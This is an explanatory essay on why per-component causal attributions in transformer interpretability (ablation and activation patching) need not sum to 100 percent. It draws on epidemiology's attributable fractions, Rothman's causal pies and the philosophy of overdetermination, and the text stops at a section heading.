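# Why causal attributions to model components need not sum to the whole behavior

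## What does it mean for attributions to add up?

Causal attribution gives each part of a neural network a number for how much that part causes some behavior of the whole. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside trained networks. Researchers often report these numbers as percentages. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a study of models that take both pictures and text, examined the parts of one such model, PaliGemma 3B, that favor an answer from background knowledge over the one in the picture. It reports that one part "alone accounts for 60.3% of the group effect".

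That figure leaves 39.7 percent for the rest of the group only if the effects of the parts add, and in general they do not. Epidemiologists found long ago that the shares of a disease due to its several causes can sum to more than 100 percent. The shares of a behavior due to the parts of a network can also sum to more than 100 percent, or to far less. If the percentages need not sum to 100, what does one component's percentage mean?

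### Components and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), made up of thousands of neurons, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

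A component is any part that an experimenter can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the field's work, has 144 heads and twelve MLP layers (*MechRL*, 2026). The newer models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers in total. Counting single MLP neurons instead gives each of those models at least 229,376 components to score.

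Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of how these parts communicate that most researchers now use. Every position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. A component reads the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is exactly a sum. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes it as

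x_i = emb(t_i) + pos(i) + Σ_c Δ_c(i)

Here x_i is the stream at position i, emb(t_i) is the vector for the token there, pos(i) is a vector for the position, and Δ_c(i) is what component c added to the stream there. The sum runs over all components in earlier layers.

The stream is an exact sum of contributions, but the behavior need not split up the same way. Later components apply nonlinear functions to the stream, and what they write depends on what everything before them wrote. Removing one head can therefore change the terms that later components contribute, even though the equation still holds.

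### Overwriting a component

Experimenters find out what a component causes by changing its output, called its activation. In ablation, they replace the activation with zero or an average. In activation patching, they replace it with the same component's activation on another input.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on a corrupted input, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. They then run it on the clean input, the Colosseum prompt, and overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. All later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream, and the experimenter measures how far the output has moved from "Rome" toward "Paris". They then repeat the patching for the next component.

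Measuring how far the output has moved requires a single number, the behavior score. A common choice is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The field's best-known test case also uses a logit difference. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", in an explanation that involves 26 attention heads. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

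Now let S be any set of components, and let v(S) be the behavior score when only the components in S work normally and baseline values overwrite all the others. Three differences matter:

- The total effect is v(all) − v(none), the difference between everything working and everything at baseline.
- The removal effect of A is v(all) − v(all except A), the drop when A alone goes to baseline. Patching in this direction is called noising.
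- The restoring effect of A is v(A alone) − v(none), the gain when A alone comes back. Patching in this direction is called denoising.

Heimersheim and Nanda say that removing a component tests whether it is necessary for the behavior and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient, and they warn that neither result implies the other. "A alone" can also mean more than one thing when components feed one another, because a clean activation pasted into a late layer already includes the effects of earlier layers. This ambiguity does not arise for two parallel components, where neither takes input from the other.

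Dividing v by the total effect turns it into a share. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses such a share to score circuits, which are subsets of components and connections proposed as the mechanism of a behavior. The score is (v(S) − v(none)) / (v(all) − v(none)), which is 0 if the circuit recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the full model. This measure is sound because it describes one set in one experiment, so there are no other shares to add to it. Problems arise when someone computes a share for each component separately and considers the shares together.

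Attributions do sum to 100 percent in an additive system, where each component has the same effect whatever state the others are in. If we start with every component at baseline and restore them one at a time, the changes at each step sum to the total effect in any network. The change from restoring a component is its restoring effect if it comes first and its removal effect if it comes last. In an additive system, this change is the same at any point in the order, so the two effects are equal, and the restoring effects and the removal effects each sum to the total.

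### Two components and a reader

The smallest case that can go wrong has two parallel components, A and B, and a third that reads both. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built it as a one-layer transformer whose residual stream is a single number x. Two heads each write a 1, and a head at baseline writes 0, so x is 2, 1 or 0. Everything else depends on the reader. If it computes max(0, x − 1), the output is 1 only when both heads work, which is a logical AND. If it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x), either head is enough, which is an OR. A reader that computes x/2 takes the average. (Chen and colleagues let their third reader pass on the plain sum; halving it keeps the total effect at 1.)

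| Reader | v(neither) | v(A) | v(B) | v(both) | Removal effects of A and B | Their sum | Restoring effects of A and B | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 200% | 0 and 0 | 0% |
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0% | 1 and 1 | 200% |
| Averages them | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 100% |

Under AND, removing either A or B eliminates the behavior. Removal therefore attributes 100 percent of the behavior to each head, and adding the two counts the same loss twice. Restoring only one head recovers nothing, since the other is still missing. Under OR, restoring either head recovers the whole behavior, but removing one changes nothing because the other suffices. A researcher who only ran these removals would report that neither head matters.

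Heads A and B write the same numbers into the stream in all three rows. The rows differ only in the component that reads the stream, so examining A and B alone cannot show which row applies.

With two components, the two sums miss the total effect by equal amounts in opposite directions. The removal effects sum to 2v(both) − v(A) − v(B) and the restoring effects to v(A) + v(B) − 2v(neither), so the mean of the two sums is the total effect, v(both) − v(neither). With three components, the mean can be wrong. Suppose the reader outputs 1 when at least two of three heads work and 0 otherwise. Removing any one head changes nothing, and neither does restoring any one, so both sums are 0 percent of a total effect of 1. The sums can also exceed 200 percent. For twelve heads under AND, the removal effects sum to 1,200 percent of the total effect.

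Attributions can sum to exactly 100 percent even when the heads' effects are not additive. Suppose heads A and B feed an AND reader, heads C and D feed an OR reader, and the behavior score is the sum of the two outputs. The total effect is 2. The removal shares of A, B, C and D are 50, 50, 0 and 0 percent, and their restoring shares are 0, 0, 50 and 50 percent. Both lists sum to 100, but every head's share differs between them.

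Conversely, a single share above 100 percent does not prove that components interact. Heimersheim and Nanda note that some heads in real models consistently work against the behavior. In an additive system, such a head could have a share of −50 percent and a helpful head a share of 150 percent. The test for interaction is whether a component's effect changes when the state of the others changes.

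### The total depends on the baseline

The size of the total effect, which is a difference from v(none), depends on what "none" means, and so does additivity. Suppose that in the two-head example an overwritten head writes 0.5 instead of 0. The stream then holds 2, 1.5 or 1 when zero, one or two heads are overwritten. The AND reader gives 1, 0.5 and 0, so each head has a share of 50 percent in both directions, and the shares sum to 100 percent instead of 200 or 0. The OR reader gives 1 in every case, so the total effect is zero and the shares are undefined.

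Nobody can say which baseline is the right one for a trained network. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the mean activation over a dataset and measures its circuits against the model with every component set to its mean. A corrupted input is a more specific baseline, and the choice of input determines what is being measured. Patching the Colosseum prompt with activations from "The Louvre is in" highlights the components that handle the landmark, while patching it with activations from an Italian version of the sentence highlights those that handle the language and may show little effect for the ones that look up the city. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

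The choice of behavior score matters in a similar way. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* also tested Qwen-VL 7B, in which 21 heads favor the answer from background knowledge. In 85.5 percent of the examples where ablating the whole group changed the model's answer, ablating a single head never did. Each head's removal effect in those examples is therefore zero when measured by changed answers, but ablating single heads still lowered the logit margin of the background-knowledge answer by 0.2 to 1.7.

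### The same arithmetic in a trained network

Real components are rarely pure AND or OR, but their separate effects can still sum to more or less than their joint effect. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that ablating eleven heads together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, while their separate removal effects summed to only 0.67, a result close to the OR row.

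In Wang's experiments, the separate effects of parts of a group of attention heads summed to more or less than the whole group's effect, depending on how the group was divided. The group was 30 heads in GPT-2 small, including the five main heads for induction, the ability to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Overwriting all 30 with their mean activations destroyed 94.7 percent of the model's gain from induction on repeated text. Overwriting only the five destroyed 60.8 percent, and overwriting only the other 25 destroyed 72.9 percent, for a sum of 133.7 percent. Wang also split the 25 into one head that passes along the previous token and the remaining 24. Overwriting these separately destroyed 1.9 and 13.5 percent, so the effects of the three parts sum to 76.2 percent.

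Both sums use the same model, baseline and behavior score, and differ only in how they divide the components. The previous-token head and the other 24 heads can probably largely substitute for each other, while the 25 together and the five induction heads probably partly depend on each other. In GPT-2-medium, a larger version of the model, even the two-part split falls short of the whole. The five induction heads get 4.7 percent and the rest of their group gets 75.4, for a total of 80.1 percent, compared with 93.4 for the whole group.

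The discrepancy matters in practice because researchers mostly score components one at a time and then use the scores to choose sets. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that single-component patching scores need not predict the effect of patching the same components together. Someone who ranked the three parts of Wang's group by the effect of removing each one would rank the previous-token head and the 24 others low, since their separate effects total only 15.4 percent, and would miss that removing both eliminates nearly three quarters of the model's ability.

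## How can the shares of a disease due to its causes exceed 100 percent?

Some people who both smoke and drink get a cancer that neither habit would have given them alone. The count of cancers due to smoking and the count due to alcohol should both include these cases, so adding the two counts includes them twice.

### Causal pies

The usual explanation relies on a model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published in 1976. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, names it as one of two models that have shaped how biomedical scientists understand causation. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, introduce it with the example of a light switch. Most people would say the switch causes the light to go on. But the light also needs power, good wiring and a working bulb, which people overlook only because they are usually in place already.

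Rothman and Greenland define a cause of a case of disease as an earlier event, condition or characteristic without which the case would not have occurred when it did, with other conditions held fixed. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together inevitably produce the disease, none of which is superfluous. Each condition in the set is called a component cause. A sufficient cause is usually drawn as a pie, with its component causes as the slices. The disease begins when a person has every slice of a pie. A disease can have several pies, and the same condition can be a slice of more than one.

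In one of their examples, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance. Many years later, the person falls on an icy path in a strong wind, with no handrail, and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice belong to the same pie, even though they acted years apart, because the fall needed both.

Each slice of a four-slice pie accounts for the whole case, rather than a quarter of it. The fall would not have happened without both the ice and the old injury, so the whole fracture is due to each of them. The slices of a pie combine as two attention heads do under an AND reader, where removing either head eliminates the entire output. Different pies are alternatives to each other, as the heads are under an OR reader.

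### Which cases the sum includes twice

The attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred if one cause had been absent. Levine (2007), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, gives the formula for a whole population:

AF = (P(D) − P(D | not exposed)) / P(D)

Here P(D) is the probability that a member of the population gets the disease over some period, and P(D | not exposed) is the same probability among people without the exposure. The formula gives the right answer only if the exposed people would have gotten the disease at the same rate as the unexposed people had they not been exposed. Among exposed people, the fraction is (R₁ − R₀) / R₁, where R₁ is their rate of disease and R₀ is the rate they would have had without the exposure.

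Rothman and Greenland apply this to hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). They assume that all differences between the rates are causal.

| | No alcohol | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsmoker | 1 | 3 |
| Smoker | 4 | 12 |

People who both smoke and drink have a disease rate of 12. If they had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so 9 of every 12 cases, or 75 percent, are attributable to smoking. If they had not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so 8 of every 12 cases, or 67 percent, are attributable to alcohol. The two fractions sum to 142 percent.

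To see where the extra cases come from, we can split the 12 by what each case needed. One is the background case, which occurs even in people who neither smoke nor drink. Smoking alone adds 3 cases and alcohol alone adds 2. That makes 6, so if nobody has more than one completed pie, the other 6 needed both habits.

| What the case needed | Cases | Prevented by not smoking | Prevented by not drinking |
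|---|---|---|---|
| Neither habit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoking only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Alcohol only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both habits | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 8 |

The 9 and the 8 add up to 17, more than the 12 cases, because both totals include the 6 joint cases. Giving up both habits would prevent 11 of the 12 cases, or 92 percent.

Two fractions do not always sum to more than 100 percent, and the condition is easy to derive. Write R(both), R(smoking), R(alcohol) and R(neither) for the four rates. The fractions sum to

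(2R(both) − R(smoking) − R(alcohol)) / R(both)

which is more than 1 exactly when R(both) is greater than R(smoking) + R(alcohol). Moving everything to the left and adding R(neither) to each side gives

R(both) − R(smoking) − R(alcohol) + R(neither) > R(neither)

The left side is the interaction contrast, I, so the fractions sum to more than 100 percent exactly when this contrast exceeds the background rate. In this example, I is 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 6, and the background rate is 1.

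Synergy alone is therefore not enough to push the sum past 100 percent. Suppose the rates were 5 for neither exposure, 7 for alcohol, 8 for smoking and 12 for both. I is then 2, so some cases still need both exposures, but the fractions sum to only 75 percent. This is because an attributable fraction divides by all the cases, including the five background cases that would occur without either exposure. Shares of a network's total effect leave the background out of the denominator. If we do the same with the original rates, smoking gets 9/11 and alcohol gets 8/11, for a sum of 155 percent. With this denominator, the sum exceeds 100 percent whenever I is positive.

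Whether the original rates show an interaction depends on the scale. Smoking multiplies the rate by four in both drinkers and nondrinkers, so a researcher who compared ratios would find no interaction.

Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, give an example with a larger overlap, lung cancer in people exposed to both smoking and asbestos. Of 35 cases per 1,000 people, 1 would occur without either exposure, 9 are due to smoking alone, 4 are due to asbestos alone, and 21 need both. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86 percent. Removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71 percent (misprinted as 61 in their preprint), so the sum is 157 percent.

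### The argument that there is no room left

In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed in a widely discussed but unpublished paper that as much as 40 percent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Many other scientists thought this was too high. Some argued that if you add up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, much less than 40 percent is left for exposures at work.

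Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because it assumes that every case of cancer has a single cause. A worker whose cancer required both tobacco and asbestos counts toward the percentages for both smoking and occupation. The critics may have had good reasons to doubt the 40 percent figure, but they could not refute it by subtracting the other causes' shares from 100.

Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) illustrates the same point with five hypothetical deaths. Removing hepatitis C would prevent three of them, removing smoking would prevent three, and removing both would prevent four. To find how many deaths would remain without either risk factor, we need the joint fraction of 80 percent, which we can't calculate from the separate fractions of 60 percent each.

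The fraction of cases attributable to several causes together does not limit how many cases another cause contributes to. Levine describes reports that put the attributable fraction for the major breast cancer risk factors at about 25 percent, which some people have taken to mean that 75 percent of the disease is not attributable to known causes. But more than 75 percent of cases could depend on unknown causes, because some cases may require both known and unknown causes.

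Rothman and Greenland also say that the sum of the fractions has no upper limit. To see why, suppose again that nobody has more than one completed pie. Each case then counts once for every listed cause that is a slice of its pie, so the fractions sum to the average number of listed causes per case. Among the smokers who drink, six cases have two listed causes, five have one and one has none, so the fractions sum to 17/12, or 142 percent. Adding genes, diet and viruses to the list can only raise the sum, and a cause that is a slice of every pie adds 100 percent.

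### Yellow shanks

Rothman and Greenland use yellow shanks in fowl to show how two causes can each account for 100 percent of cases. Some strains develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn will see yellow shanks in only one strain and conclude that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white corn, and concludes that the trait is due to diet. Each farmer is right about what makes the difference on that farm. But every bird with yellow shanks needed both the genes and the corn, and Rothman and Greenland see "no reasonable way to allocate a portion of the causation" to either.

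They think the same is true of every disease, so all disease is 100 percent inherited and also 100 percent environmental. They admit that the argument may seem far-fetched for deaths by lightning, where the genetic causes they suggest include traits that affect athletic ability and so the chance of being outdoors. It is much more convincing for phenylketonuria, a genetic condition that leads to severe intellectual disability only in people whose diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. Doctors can prevent the disability by changing the diet.

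Phenylketonuria also shows that an attributable fraction depends on the population. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, point out that the fraction of intellectual disability attributable to the gene would approach zero in a population where everyone ate little phenylalanine. The gene would work as before, but the rest of its pie would be missing. In general, a component cause has a larger effect where the other slices of its pies are more common.

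### When the fractions are too small

In the examples so far, nobody has completed more than one pie. When people complete two, the error goes the other way. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) describes a hypothetical study in which liver cancer has two sufficient causes. One consists of a gene deletion, exposure to aflatoxin (a toxin from mold) and an unknown factor. The other consists of hepatitis C, alcohol and a different unknown factor. For 12 years, the study follows 100 people with the gene deletion and 100 otherwise identical people without it.

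Five people with the deletion get liver cancer, and so do three of those without it, so the attributable fraction is (5 − 3)/5, or 40 percent. But three of the five got their cancer from the pie that includes the deletion, so the deletion was a cause in 60 percent of the cases. The difference is due to one person who completed the aflatoxin pie first and the hepatitis pie later. Their counterpart, who had everything but the deletion, got liver cancer from the hepatitis pie before the study ended, so comparing the two at the end makes it seem that the deletion had no effect.

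If a second person had also completed both pies in this order, the fraction would have dropped to 20 percent, and with a third it would have been zero. The deletion would then have caused three of the five cancers without visibly affecting the number of cases. Likewise, removing either head alone under an OR reader changes nothing.

Gatto and Campbell show that this redundancy increases when slices are more common and when pies share them. Suppose that exposed people need one more condition to complete one pie and two others to complete a separate pie. If each condition occurs independently in 40 percent of them, 6.4 percent will complete both pies. If the pies share a slice, two conditions are enough to complete both, and 16 percent will do so. Matching people more closely on known risk factors does not solve the problem, because it arises even when the two groups are perfectly comparable.

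Greenland and Robins had earlier introduced terms for the two ways of counting. An excess case is one that would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. An etiologic case is one in which the exposure contributed to the disease, even if the person would have become ill later in the study anyway. Every excess case is therefore also etiologic. The formula (R₁ − R₀)/R₁, applied to the risk of becoming a case by the end of a study, counts only excess cases.

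Their extreme example is rabies among Americans born in 1860. Rabies killed everyone who developed its symptoms, so its etiologic fraction is 100 percent. But they would all have died within 120 years anyway, so the excess fraction over that period is zero.

Suppose that 24 soldiers get leukemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation from a nuclear test, and that 18 of them would have had it by then without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25 percent. If the radiation caused six of the cancers and had nothing to do with the other 18, the etiologic fraction is also 25 percent. But the radiation may instead have brought on all 24 leukemias five years early. Without it, six of the soldiers would still have been free of leukemia at the 20-year mark, and the other 18 would have become ill by then, but later than they did. The etiologic fraction is then 100 percent.

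Both possibilities predict 24 cases instead of 18, so comparing case counts cannot distinguish them, however large the study. Deciding between them requires strong assumptions about the biology. Greenland and Robins discuss legislation that would grant full compensation only if the probability that the exposure caused the plaintiff's disease was above 50 percent. If the radiation caused only six of the cancers, no soldier would qualify. If it made all of them occur earlier, every soldier would.

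Etiologic fractions therefore sum to the average number of listed causes per case. If the exposures never prevent disease, each excess fraction is less than or equal to the corresponding etiologic fraction.

### When synergy and redundancy cancel

A population can contain both synergy and redundancy, and the two can cancel exactly. Pearce and Greenland show this with a cohort of two people and two exposures, E1 and E2. In the table, 1 means the person gets the disease.

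| | Neither | E1 only | E2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1: either exposure is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 2: needs both exposures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average risk | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each exposure alone raises the average risk by 50 percentage points and the two together raise it by 100, so the effects add exactly and the interaction contrast is zero. When both people have both exposures, removing either exposure prevents one of the two cases, so each exposure's attributable fraction is 50 percent. But person 2 gets the disease only when exposed to both. The averages would be the same if person 1 responded only to E1 and person 2 only to E2, with no interaction in either person.

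So fractions that sum to exactly 100 percent do not show that each case has one cause. If neither exposure ever prevents the disease, the interaction contrast equals the proportion of people who need both exposures to get the disease (synergy) minus the proportion for whom either is enough (redundancy). We cannot work out from it how much there is of each.

This also affects the head and neck cancer example. Its interaction contrast of 6 is consistent with 6 cases that needed both habits, but equally with 8 that needed both, 2 for which either was enough, 1 due to smoking only, none due to alcohol only and 1 background case. Either way, not smoking prevents 9 of the 12 cases and not drinking prevents 8, so the shares add up to 142 percent. But the number of cases counted in both shares can be anything from 6 to 8.

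### Should the shares be made to sum?

Some epidemiologists regard sums above 100 percent as a defect. Chen and Lee (2018), in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways*, write that such a sum "makes no sense" and that the attributable fraction needs correction. They are partly concerned with lawsuits, where such sums do cause a problem. Greenland and Robins had already noted that if each responsible party pays its attributable fraction of a victim's loss, the payments can total more than the loss. With Pearce and Greenland's figures, a lung cancer patient exposed to both smoking and asbestos would collect 157 percent of the loss.

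To fix this, Chen and Lee favor causal-pie weights, which depend on which kind of pie produced each case rather than on what would happen without each exposure. Smokers who drink can get cancer from a pie that contains neither habit, only smoking, only alcohol, or both. Every case comes from exactly one of these, so the four proportions must sum to 100 percent. To estimate them, Chen and Lee assume that exposures never prevent disease and that the unknown slices of each kind of pie arrive at random at a constant rate. The probability that a case came from a given kind of pie is then that pie's rate divided by the sum of the rates of all the pies possible for that person. If we apply this to the head and neck cancer example, the rates are 1, 3, 2 and 6, so the weights are 8 percent for neither habit, 25 percent for smoking alone, 17 percent for alcohol alone and 50 percent for the two together.

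These numbers are a valid description of the cases if the assumptions hold. But the weights sum to 100 percent only because the joint cases have their own entry, and smoking still has no single number. To find the share of cases that involved smoking, we have to add 25 and 50, which gives the original 75 percent. The same calculation for alcohol gives 67 percent.

Getting one share per cause requires a rule for dividing the joint cases, and that rule cannot be determined from the data. For lawsuits, Chen and Lee assign an exposure half of the cases that it produced together with a second, independently arising factor, but they count all of these cases when they estimate the benefit of removing the exposure. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but the half is a convention. In the cancer example, splitting the joint cases equally would give smoking 50 percent and alcohol 42 percent.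 Averaging over the order in which the two causes are added, the approach behind Shapley values, would give the same shares. Neither number is the proportion of cases that quitting would prevent. Greenland and Robins say that how to divide the compensation for joint cases is a legal question, not a scientific one, since each exposure was necessary for all of them.

Another way to avoid the overlap is to assign each death or illness to a single cause. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* criticizes the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international effort to measure lost health, for doing this. The practice makes the causes falsely appear independent, and eliminating one may not reduce lost health by the amount assigned to it.

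A year before Chen and Lee's paper appeared, Krieger (2017) made a detailed case against forcing causes to sum to 100 percent in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*. Her best example is Richard Doll and Richard Peto's 1981 table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States, which attributed 35 percent of deaths to diet, 30 to tobacco, 4 to occupation and various amounts to other factors. The best estimates sum to 97 percent. Doll and Peto knew that the causes overlapped. They wrote that they would ignore this and hoped that nobody would add the numbers, but people did. When Peto published nearly the same table in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more" and noted that the listed figures added up to about 100 only by coincidence.

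Krieger also objects to treating the share of variation that a factor explains as the share of cases that it causes. In 2015, Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein reported a correlation of 0.81 between a tissue's lifetime risk of cancer and the number of stem cell divisions in it. They squared this to get 65 percent, and attributed that much of the variation to chance mutations and only a third to environment and inheritance. Krieger cites a reply by Clarice Weinberg and Dmitri Zaykin, who imagine a new carcinogen that doubles the rate of every cancer in the study. Half of all cases would then be due to the carcinogen, but the correlation would stay the same, because every tissue's risk would rise by the same factor.

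Krieger overstates the arithmetic when she says that the contributions of multiple causes must add up to more than 100 percent. The rates of 5, 7, 8 and 12 above are a counterexample for two causes. Her claim is right for a complete list of causes if every pie has at least two slices and nobody completes more than one pie, since each case then counts at least twice. She says the error persists because scientists keep setting nature against nurture, but that explains only some of her cases. For example, she criticizes the County Health Rankings, a US project that leaves out genes and assigns 40 percent of the responsibility for health to social and economic factors, 30 to behavior, 20 to clinical care and 10 to the physical environment.

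Her main objection does apply to such lists, because they give each cause its own part of a fixed whole. Causal-pie weights avoid the objection as long as the joint cases have a separate entry.

Krieger instead recommends estimating what a particular change would do. One study she cites estimated that a minimum wage of $15 an hour in New York City would have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths. That estimate doesn't have to fit into a total with the effects of other policies. Levine similarly argues that an attributable fraction measures how much disease is preventable only if some intervention would remove the excess risk and change nothing else. For obesity, persuading people to change their diet and exercise would affect mortality very differently from widespread liposuction, so the number of deaths prevented depends on the method.

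## Does the causal-pie argument carry over to a neural network?

To draw causal pies for a network, we first have to define its behavior as something that either happens or doesn't, like a disease. We can set a threshold for the behavior score, or check whether the model still outputs the right token. A sufficient cause is then a set of components that produces the behavior when we overwrite all the others with baseline values, and that has no smaller subset that does the same. Each component in the set is one slice of the pie.

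### A behavior with two pies

Suppose the behavior score is 1 when components A and B both work or when C works, and 0 otherwise. The pies are {A, B} and {C}.

| Working components | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing any one component leaves a complete pie, so all three removal effects are 0. But removing A and C together, or B and C together, breaks both pies and destroys the behavior.

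The restoring effects are 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. They sum to 100 percent of the total effect, so a researcher who ran only this experiment might conclude that C is the whole explanation. A and B look irrelevant in both experiments, although together they can produce the behavior without C. Their importance shows up only when C is at baseline, where removing either one eliminates the entire score.

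A and B are still causes under the philosopher J. L. Mackie's definition. Mackie defines a cause as a part of some condition that is sufficient for the effect but not necessary for it. The part is not sufficient by itself, but the condition would not be sufficient without it. *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) connects this definition to Rothman's pies. A does nothing alone, but the pair {A, B} fails without it. The pair is sufficient for the behavior but not necessary, because C can replace it. A component can therefore be a cause in Mackie's sense and still score zero in both directions of patching.

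### When two components must share a pie

The same data can sometimes fit more than one list of pies. *General Theory for Interactions in Sufficient Cause Models with Dichotomous Exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) gives an example with three causes, X1, X2 and X3. The outcome occurs only with X2 alone, X3 alone, X1 and X2, X1 and X3, or all three. Two pies, "X2 without X3" and "X3 without X2", account for the first four combinations. For the last one, we can add either the pie {X1, X2} or the pie {X1, X3}. Both lists give the right outcome for every combination, so we cannot tell, even with complete data, whether X1 shares a pie with X2 or with X3.

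Other pairs of causes appear together in some pie in every possible description, which is called a sufficient cause interaction. VanderWeele and Richardson prove that two causes have one exactly when, for some individual and some setting of the other causes, the outcome occurs with both causes but not with either one alone. In the example above, A and B pass this test when C is at baseline but fail it when C works, because the score is then 1 regardless of A and B. Testing pairs only in the otherwise intact model can therefore miss the interaction.

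Epidemiologists cannot run this test on one person, who either smoked or did not, so they need a test that uses averages. VanderWeele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, derived tests that work even if the exposures sometimes prevent the disease. For two causes without confounding, it is enough that

R(both) > R(first only) + R(second only)

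This is also the condition for two attributable fractions to sum to more than 100 percent, so if they do, the two causes must share a pie. With the head and neck cancer rates, 12 exceeds 3 + 4 by 5, so at least 5 of the 12 cases would not have occurred with only one of the habits. If the exposures never prevent the disease, a positive interaction contrast is enough to show that they share a pie.

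Two causes can share a pie without working together in one mechanism. VanderWeele and Richardson imagine a trait that either of two proteins can block, and two gene variants that each stop the production of one protein. The trait appears only in people with both variants, so the variants share a pie, but each acts on its own protein. Similarly, two attention heads could each switch off a different component that suppresses the behavior. Patching would show that the behavior needs both heads, but not why it needs them.

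### Two rocks and one bottle

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability researchers have inherited a known problem from the counterfactual theory of causation. On this theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have shattered it, then the shattering depends on neither throw, because the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had not.

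To show how overdetermination could arise in a network, Mueller describes a neuron that predicts country names. Two other neurons, one that responds to geographical terms and one that responds to political terms, can each drive it almost to its maximum. When a text contains both kinds of terms, removing either of these two neurons makes little difference, so a search that tests one neuron at a time could discard both. Text with only one kind of term would reveal the effect of the neuron that responds to it, which is one reason Mueller recommends varied data.

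Mueller's example of preemption is backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. Mueller says ablation would find the main head but would find the backup only after the main head is gone. This is true only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss. If it replaced the main head perfectly, as Billy's rock would have replaced Suzy's, removing the main head would leave the score unchanged and the researcher would miss both heads.

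Mueller also recommends both removing and activating each component, and keeping it if removing it weakens the behavior or activating it produces the behavior. This method finds both rock-throwers, and it finds C in the example above but misses A and B. To find them, a researcher would have to remove C and then test the others again. Mueller acknowledges that only a test of every combination is guaranteed to find the full mechanism, and suggests greedy search as a compromise.

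A component can also affect a second component that affects the output, yet have no effect on the output. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking and ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller reexamined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. One part of the circuit promoted the next item in a sequence but had no inputs from other parts. When Mueller measured effects on that part's activation instead of on the model's output, the analysis found earlier parts that detect particular numbers and increasing sequences.

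Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components of a network cause the same effect, their contributions will often add up rather than duplicate each other. Removing any one of these components then measurably changes the effect, so a search over single components can find each of them.

I think this concession supports the search for components more than it supports the scores. When components are partly redundant, each one can still be detectable but receive too small a share. For example, the effects of removing eleven heads in GPT-2 small one at a time summed to about half the effect of removing them all together.

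### How networks differ from populations

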